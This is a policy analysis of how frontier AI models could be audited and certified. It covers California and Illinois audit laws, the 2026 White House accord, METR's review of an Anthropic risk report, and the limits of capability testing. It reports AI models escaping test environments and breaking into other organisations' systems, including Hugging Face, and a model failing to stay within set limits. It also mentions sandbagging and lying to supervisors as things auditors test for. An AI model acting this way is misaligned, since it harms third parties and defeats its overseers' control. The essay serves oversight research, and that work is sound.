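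Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included a version of this idea in the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, CAISI would license "independent verification organisations" and set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules. Each large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The organisation would check whether the developer was complying with the act and whether its safety framework, risk monitoring and safeguards were adequate. CAISI would receive the findings and could refer a case to the Attorney General. It could also suspend or revoke an organisation's licence.

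California enacted a much weaker version when the governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating AI auditors as independent verification organisations. Applicants must describe their qualifications and their proposed tests and methods. They may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for withdrawing a designation, for instance over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report.

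According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the companion law creates a register, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the AI controls needed to comply with California law. Auditors may not assess their own work or assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while working on the audit.

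Under AB 1405, an auditor registers by sending the state a description of its services, standards and procedures, which the state publishes with a notice that this is not an endorsement. Registration is not accreditation, but designation under SB 813 comes closer, because the agency has to consider the applicant's expertise and independence.

### What a certificate earns the developer in law

SB 813 does not require a California developer to hire one of these organisations, and doing so gives the developer little legal protection. The law defines no certificate or pass mark, and it rules out state endorsement of any model. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the audit alone will not defeat the claim. Because the wording covers the performance of an audit,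 whatever its result, a plaintiff could presumably point to an audit whose warnings the developer had ignored.

According to *California Senate Bill SB813*, a summary by the legislation tracker LegiPlex, an earlier version of the bill would have given private bodies the authority to certify AI systems. It would also have created a legal presumption that might have protected developers of certified models in civil suits.

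There is a reasonable argument for giving certified developers legal protection. In a voluntary scheme, a developer needs a reason to pay an examiner and open its records, and a lower risk of losing a lawsuit is a strong one. With a clear standard, a careful company would also know what it has to do.

However, this protection would harm people who had no part in the arrangement. In the earlier invented example, a good test still passed 40 unsafe models out of 200. Those are the certified models most likely to hurt someone, and the mistaken certificates would weaken the victims' claims. A developer that was safe from lawsuits would also have less reason to look for dangers its certifier had missed, and more reason to buy the cheapest certificate that provided the protection.

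California's compromise avoids most of this harm but gives developers little incentive to volunteer. Brundage and colleagues suggest other incentives. Governments could require the AI companies they buy from to carry explicit insurance for AI risks and to undergo audits, especially when buying for health and defence. An insurer would then have its own reason to want a strict audit. These measures would reward developers without taking anything from the people they might harm, so they seem preferable to a legal shield.

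For now, the California laws mainly lay the groundwork for an AI auditing profession that barely exists. Earlier versions of several state bills, including California's 2025 frontier AI law, required independent audits, but legislators removed the requirement before passage. Industry groups opposing AB 1405 called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked agreed procedures and rules of professional conduct. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects audit requirements to follow now that California has begun to build the infrastructure.

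### When developers can choose their certifier

Competition between certifiers may lower standards, because the developer is the customer. A certifier that fails many models could lose business to one that fails few. Even if every certifier keeps its standards high, a developer can benefit from trying more than one.

In the invented example, suppose the 160 unsafe and 40 safe models that the good test rejected all go to a second certifier that is just as accurate but makes its mistakes independently. It passes 32 of the unsafe models and 38 of the safe ones. That makes 72 unsafe models among 870 certified, or about 8%, compared with 5% when developers had only one attempt. If the second certifier catches only 30% of unsafe models, it passes 112 of them, and the unsafe share rises to 16%. That is about as bad as the gamed test in the earlier table, even though the first certifier used the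 good test.

The effect would be smaller if certifiers tended to make the same mistakes, and larger if developers could try a third or fourth certifier. Regulators could prevent most of it by requiring developers to disclose every attempt, or by choosing the certifier for them. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms that would stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the non-profit board that inspects the accountants of US listed companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

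In California, a registered auditor gives its report to the developer, and neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires anyone to publish it. The yearly reports that verification organisations send to the state cover their methods and funding but not their verdicts. A customer who sees a favourable audit may therefore never learn that another auditor reached the opposite conclusion.

### Auditing the whole company

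A test of one model can miss dangers elsewhere in the company. A developer might protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen. Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of frontier developers.

He and his co-authors want auditors to examine the company's models and safeguards, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware matters partly because a gap in the records of computing use could point to an undisclosed training run. Governance includes who can approve a release and whether staff follow the written rules. An auditor who knows how the company produces its documents can also better judge how far to trust them.

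The table describes their four AI Assurance Levels. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since a very thorough audit could find that its safeguards are poor.

| Assurance level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to several versions of a model, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Possible already |
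| 2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to the systems' inner workings, test logs, computing records and staff | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results, policies that staff do not follow | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Subtler errors, changes in a model's behaviour, undisclosed training | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
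| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception by the company | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

At level 1, auditors run their own tests but largely accept what the company tells them. They might conclude that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but better elicitation might have revealed that ability. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own evaluations, look for sandbagging and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

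The company could correct factual errors before the auditors finished, but it should have no undue influence over their conclusions. Its board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The report would list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and the conclusions would lapse if those assumptions stopped being true. This gives outsiders more information than a simple pass, but a busy customer may notice that an audit took place and miss that it was at the lowest level.

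The paper reports early pilots at level 1. It recommends that leading companies work with auditors and governments to test methods for levels 3 and 4, because much of the necessary technology is not ready. The dates in the table are therefore closer to targets than to firm forecasts.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois went further than California in July 2026 by requiring outside audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law, SB 315, as broadly similar to those of California and New York except for this requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

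The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an independent auditor every year if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the company may make the auditor read the unredacted versions on its premises and restrict note-taking.

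The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the relevant section of the act, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, neither of which has a right to the full report. The company makes the redactions itself but must describe and justify them. The audit provisions do not make a model's release depend on the outcome.

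A more basic objection is that the audit mostly checks a company against its own rules. The act requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including dangerous abilities, theft of weights and the company's internal use of its models, but the developer decides what to promise. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and another promises only that senior staff will discuss the test results. The second company could get a clean audit after releasing a model the first would have had to withhold. A strict promise also gives an auditor more chances to find a violation, so companies have a reason to promise less.

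The act does not expressly require the auditor to test a model either. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". California's industry groups had complained that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, and that problem will remain unless someone writes such standards before 2028.

Supporters can reply that checking promises is useful because an outsider cannot see whether a company really ran the tests it described. The act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot quietly drop a promise. These provisions make promises harder to break, but they do not strengthen weak ones.

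The Obernolte–Trahan draft addresses this more directly by covering whether a developer's framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer follows it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use regulations and industry best practice alongside the company's own policies, and to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. Illinois has left room for a stricter federal system, since a developer could satisfy the state law by complying with a federal law that the state designates as equivalent or stronger.

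Auditors still need an outside standard for judging adequacy, and Hassabis's body could write one. It could set the tests and pass marks while separate auditors checked whether companies met them, much as Bengio suggested. That would keep developers from writing the criteria for their own audits, provided the body stopped relying on developers to write its tests.

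## The case for developers testing themselves, and the case against it

Under self-policing, the developer sets its own tests, runs them and judges the results. Public agencies and private auditors depend on the developer for most of what they learn about a model, and defenders of self-policing doubt that an examiner who knows less about a model will judge it better.

A developer's staff know what went into the training data, how earlier versions misbehaved, and which prompts and tools bring out the model's full ability. They can test throughout training and change course when a dangerous ability first appears, whereas an examiner who gets the model 30 days before release sees little more than the finished model. In-house testing also protects secrets. Every outsider who handles the weights is another target for thieves, and a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen would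 itself be dangerous.

Self-testing can also change as quickly as the models do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) warns that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Anthropic wanted a law requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, declare that they were following it, and summarise their tests when they released a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who exposed it. Anthropic presented this as an interim step, and within a year it was proposing outside evaluators and a government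 power to block releases.

Developers that police themselves also face outside pressure. Business customers can leave a careless supplier, injured people can sue, and journalists can compare a company's published promises with its conduct. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and a government agency tests samples afterwards. But that agency also writes the standards and can order a recall, so the example supports letting developers run the tests more than letting them decide what counts as a pass.

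### Objections to any official approval

Some defenders of self-policing object to giving officials power over models, however good the officials' tests are. Many people now use language models to learn about politics, medicine or religion. Officials who must approve a model before the public can use it could refuse one whose answers embarrass them, or hint that changing the answers would speed up approval. Partly for this reason, American courts are more suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance than of penalties afterwards, though how far free-speech law protects a model's release is unsettled.

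The suspension of Fable 5 makes this worry more plausible, since officials acted without published criteria. But a test of whether a model can break into a computer network does not involve its political opinions, and a statute could limit examiners to such tests. The objection is much stronger against vague criteria such as "harmful" or "misleading" content.

The economic objection is that officials are blamed for approving a dangerous model but rarely for delaying a useful one, so they will tend to ask for too much. President Trump makes a different argument in NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), where he describes a race with China that has no "second place" and promises never to stifle AI's growth.

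These objections are to state power, so they do not apply to voluntary certificates from a private body. Someone who distrusts officials could still trust an independent examiner more than the developer.

### The conflict of interest

The main argument against self-policing has four premises:

- The developer gains from releasing its model.
- Other people bear much of the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous.
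- Outsiders cannot check what the developer says about safety.
- Rivals take customers from a company that delays.

If all of these are true, the developer has a strong incentive to conclude that its model is safe, and nobody outside is well placed to correct it. Even honest staff have to decide which odd results to investigate and when to stop looking, and a launch date can influence both decisions.

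In an invented example, a developer can earn $200 million by releasing a model now instead of testing it for three more months, and its customers would gain another $100 million from having it sooner. There is a 1% chance that the model will cause $50 billion of damage that the extra tests would have prevented. The expected damage is $500 million, which is more than the combined gain of $300 million, so society would do better to wait. But if the developer could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is $100 million, and it can still expect to profit from releasing the model now.

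Liability law weakens the premise that others bear the harm. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, perhaps through compulsory insurance, its expected cost would rise to $500 million and it would wait. But victims would have to prove that a particular model caused their losses, and some of the worst harms would exceed any company's assets.

Competition can push a developer to release a model too early even if it is liable for all the damage the model causes. Suppose a three-month delay would normally cost the developer $200 million, but would cost $600 million if a rival were about to launch, because customers would switch. The developer would then release the model without delay if it expected to pay less than $600 million in damages. The extra $400 million is business that would otherwise go to the rival, so the public gains nothing when the developer rushes to keep it. Only a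 rule that delays both companies, or an agreement between them to wait, removes this pressure.

Disclosure laws mainly weaken the premise that outsiders cannot check a developer's testing. If developers had to publish their test results, customers and insurers could avoid careless developers, and a ban on false statements would make the results more believable. Publication might also reduce the reward for rushing, if customers could see that the faster company had skipped a test. A developer would still gain from releasing a model under either law, but so does every manufacturer that releases a product, and the gain shrinks if customers care enough about safety.

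Events in 2026 support the premise about harm to others. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by late September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. So in-house testing carries its own risks. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NEPM that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

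### What became of the 2023 commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing their models by simulated attack, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could and could not do.

Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

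A company could keep a promise and still score zero, because the researchers gave a zero whenever they found no adequate documents from the company itself, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. The scores therefore do not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. A developer may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, and the commitment to guard them barely applied to some of the companies, which hardly develop models at all. The scores also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway.

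The study is better evidence that outsiders could not tell which companies had kept their commitments than that companies had broken them. More than a year after the first companies signed, researchers who had reviewed hundreds of documents still could not distinguish broken promises from those kept but not documented. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show fulfilment, fit each company's business, and require some public account of progress, such as a report after six months.

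The change of US president also tested the commitments. Before Trump returned to office, reporters asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises to Biden. Only some explicitly said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

### A pledge to pause, and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging to pause development of more capable models if stronger safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

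The change has a reasonable defence. If the most cautious developer stops while the others continue, less cautious companies may end up with the most capable models. But this defence depends on the premise that rivals influence a developer's safety decisions, and it shows how little a voluntary pledge can guarantee. Anthropic could withdraw the promise without anyone else's consent when competition had made it harder to keep.

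However, developers did limit access to models and pause training in 2026. Before June, Anthropic had given access to its Mythos model only to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks (Fortune, 2026). After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after similar incidents.

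In late September OpenAI shelved its planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Sam Altman said the next day that pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model", NEPM reports.

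The GPT-6.1 decision is the best evidence for self-policing in this record. OpenAI found a problem through its own tests and gave up a planned release despite fierce competition. A crude version of the conflict-of-interest argument would not lead us to expect this. The summer pauses are weaker evidence because they came after models had already broken into other organisations' systems. The government had also forced two Anthropic models off the market in June, so companies had reason to fear the consequences of not acting.

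In all these cases, the company alone decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume. Outsiders also hear about the models that a developer withholds, but not about the dangerous ones that its tests miss. The pauses therefore show that in-house tests sometimes catch an unsafe model, but not how often.

### METR's review of a developer's risk report

Anthropic's new policy relies on risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. In the February 2026 report, it claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would lead to catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The worry is that such automation could rapidly speed up the development of weapons or more powerful AI. METR reviewed this section of the report with access to some unpublished material.

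Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so a model that could not automate AI research was unlikely to automate, say, weapons research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be conclusive, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

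METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several weaknesses in this evidence. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey results would have been the same if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low. METR also doubted that employees could judge such questions accurately, partly because of its own earlier studies of how AI affects programmers' productivity.

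The way Anthropic ran the survey could also have pushed the answers towards low risk. The introduction told employees that their answers would help to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. When five employees did not at first choose "Unlikely", Anthropic asked them to clarify their answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Nobody asked the other 11 employees whether they had underestimated the risk, so the follow-up could correct only answers that overstated it.

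One of the five participants never directly answered whether the model met the threshold, but Anthropic wrote that none of them believed it did. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Readers of the published report could not have found the error, which came to light in Anthropic's private correspondence with METR.

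METR also objected that Anthropic had assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, and that it had considered only full automation. A model that did all the engineering, experiments and analysis could greatly speed up AI progress even if humans still chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that were not in the report. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do such research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model substantially automating any field that mattered for the risk. An examiner deciding whether to let Anthropic release the model would not have had this evidence from public use. METR writes that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

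Anthropic and METR began the review on 6 March, and METR published two versions of it on 8 May. The second took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, including one to the miscounted answer. METR recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording and offer an option such as "below 1%". It also suggested tracking early signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently the company's training methods use computing power.

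The episode gives some support to both sides. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, and Anthropic had shown unpublished evidence to likely critics. But the flaws METR found mostly made the risk look lower than the evidence justified, as would be expected from a developer with a conflict of interest. The outside check also depended on Anthropic, which could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

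Anthropic published its next risk report in August. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to hold it to its public mission, can request an outside review of the report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the blogger thezvi.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord goes slightly further than self-policing because it includes an outside auditor, but it leaves the company in charge.

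The accord describes four layers of oversight. CNA (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies and members of the White House AI task force agreed on dates for them.

| Layer | What the company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
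| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

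The companies must also draft cybersecurity and biosecurity plans by the end of December, according to *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026).

A company that does none of this faces no penalty. Before the White House released the text, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, as Gold and Talcott (2026) report in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, but the accord specifies none. Trump called it "morally binding". Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, criticises the wording because the signatories "believe" that each company "should" put the four layers in place, and no one can show that a company has broken a belief. The word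 "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly and establish standards. The text ends more firmly, with a statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The accord also covers only those who signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

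The December dates improve on the 2023 commitments because they give outsiders a set day to ask whether a company has done what it promised. Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The government may also ask for more. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter in October, with 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on risks that include the control of models.

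For now, the signatories decide most of what would make an audit informative. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and the companies will develop the standards among themselves. Desai (2026) observes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The omissions Desai lists are real, though her firm sells such assessments and would profit from stricter rules.

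As in Illinois, the auditor would mostly check the company against its own aims, because the accord's only test is whether the controls are "operating as intended". The accord does not require that anyone outside the company see the auditor's findings, or that the company fix problems before a release.

Companies also have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to check, so an auditor could help write those standards in January and later judge its own work. Desai warns that such an auditor may not be objective.

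## The case that no certificate can yet be trusted

A competent, honest auditor with no conflicts of interest, working under the White House accord, could still be unable to tell whether a model is safe. Some supporters of outside testing, including people who evaluate models for a living, think this is the field's main problem. They want examiners to look at models before release, but they doubt that anyone should yet take a pass to mean that a model is safe.

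Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. She expects evaluations to become even less accurate as they move from a single model to a whole product, then to several AI agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

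### Tests that measure something else

Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it claims to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, explain it with GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. The test is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Models answer short word problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one.

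A model can do well on GSM8K without reasoning, for instance if the questions were in its training data. Models score significantly lower on similar, newly written questions, which suggests that this has happened. A model can also reason correctly and still lose marks because it misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school maths, but that anyone who treats it as a test of "logical reasoning" needs a further argument. A certifier who calls a model "safe" because it refused a set of requests is making a much larger inference.

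Bean and colleagues began their review with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and they used a small language model to screen those down to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each one.

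| What the reviewers found | Share |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what its benchmark measures | 78.2% of papers |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of the definitions given |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% of benchmarks |
| The paper gives uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% of papers |
| The paper presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of papers |

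The lack of statistics matters more for a certificate than for a research paper, because a certificate needs a pass mark. Suppose a model must score 50% or lower on a test of dangerous knowledge to pass, and it scores 47% on 200 questions. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the examiner cannot tell whether the model's true score is above or below the limit. With 2,000 questions, the margin would shrink to about 2 points.

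Difficulties unrelated to what a test measures can also make a model look safer than it is. About a fifth of the benchmarks require at least some answers in a strict computer-readable format, and a model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong loses the mark. In a maths test that is unfair to the model, but in a test of weapons knowledge the lower score is falsely reassuring.

Defenders of testing can fairly reply that the review covers only academic benchmarks. It leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, and it could not include those that government institutes keep private. Its percentages are also approximate. When two reviewers judged the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Examiners can also choose tasks that closely resemble the real danger. If a model takes over a realistic copy of a company network,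 for example, there is little doubt about what the test measured. The argument is much stronger against certificates for "harmlessness", which Bean and colleagues cite as an example of a property with no settled definition.

### Risks without an agreed measure

For some risks, examiners have not agreed on even a flawed test. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would have developers evaluate their models for loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and for progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Khan, in her commentary on the blueprint, finds no accepted way to measure either. She adds that there are no agreed methods even for evaluating models' abilities in cyberattack and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

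Loss of control is harder to measure than hacking. An examiner can measure hacking by counting the networks that a model breaks into. For loss of control, the examiner might count attempts to leave a test environment or lies to a supervisor, but would then need to know how well those counts predict what a more capable model does with more freedom. The measurement of self-improvement is also still improvised. Anthropic, for example, asked 16 employees whether Claude could replace a junior researcher.

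The blueprint proposes that CAISI develop the methods with the developers. Khan considers this the plan's most lasting source of influence, since "whoever defines the RSI [recursive self-improvement] benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". The blueprint also never defines "severe risk", which its duties to evaluate models and protect whistleblowers both depend on. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

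A law can therefore come into force before its tests exist. Legislators can require developers to evaluate loss of control from a set date, but developing the test takes staff, experiments and some agreement among experts, which may take years. The delay does the most harm if the same law cancels state rules on the day it takes effect. California's frontier AI law already has definitions and penalties. If Congress overrode it before CAISI had working methods, it would replace duties that a court could enforce with duties that nobody could yet check.

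OpenAI's text says the override should come "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", a condition that could be met on paper while CAISI is still designing the tests. Congress could close this gap by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI had published its methods and shown that it could use them.

California also legislated before settling the question of standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, while experts he had assembled were still considering whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit. Their advice was due in November, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). This order does little harm in California, because SB 813 lets developers choose whether to hire a verification organisation.

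Some advocates of audits think the law should require them before standards exist. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong about New York's AI law, accepts that there is no authoritative standard for judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, but argues that the legal duty to be assessed must come before the rules that define adequacy. This is plausible, because few people will build a profession, or pay for the research behind it, before anyone has to buy its services.

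The danger is that audits done before accepted tests exist will be superficial. In a 2025 talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) warned that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores the real risks. Requiring audits early seems sensible if auditors may report that no accepted test exists for a given risk. If they can only report "pass" or "fail", it would be better to wait.

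### Proving that a model lacks an ability

An examiner who watches a model break into a test network knows that the model can do it. If the model fails, the examiner knows only that it failed with those prompts, those tools and that much computing power. A certificate that a model lacks a dangerous ability depends on such failures, which are weaker evidence than successes.

Repeating the test helps, but it takes many attempts to show that a model's success rate is low. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts on average, with each attempt independent of the others. It has a 37% chance of failing all of an examiner's 100 attempts (0.99<sup>100</sup>), but an attacker who tries 500 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. As a rule of thumb, if all *n* attempts fail, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/*n*.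 That is 3% after 100 failures and 1% after 300, and it applies only to attempts made under the same conditions.

Computing budget is one of those conditions. Examiners usually cap the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can process during an attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, reported experiments with the security firm Irregular in which AISI raised its cap to 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

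AISI illustrates the effect with a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might solve 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If a regulator had set the limit at 20%, the same model, with unchanged weights, would pass at 2 million tokens and, at that rate, cross the limit at about 14 million.

In July, a second study, the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, extended the work to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. One of the institute's simulated network attacks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The researchers also estimated that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens, succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens,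 the estimate rises to 14 hours.

A certifier that sets a low cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first, and those probably include the most harmful ones. In AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens a model needs grow with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Newer models also gain more from a higher cap, so a cap that was adequate last year may hide more this year. Among models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of progress is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

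The UK AI Security Institute still uses the lower cap for some purposes. It explained in May that without this cap, models succeed so often on its narrow cyber tasks that it cannot calculate a time horizon. A common cap also lets it compare models. The lower cap is reasonable for tracking progress, but it would be a poor basis for certifying that a model lacks an ability.

There are two good replies to the argument from elicitation. The first is that more computing does not help everywhere. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, such as by running code. It is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra computing no longer extends what a model can do. Once scores have levelled off, a failure is much better evidence that the model cannot do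 the task. The second reply is that large budgets are affordable. In the March experiments, an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 300 attempts at one task would cost about $3,000.

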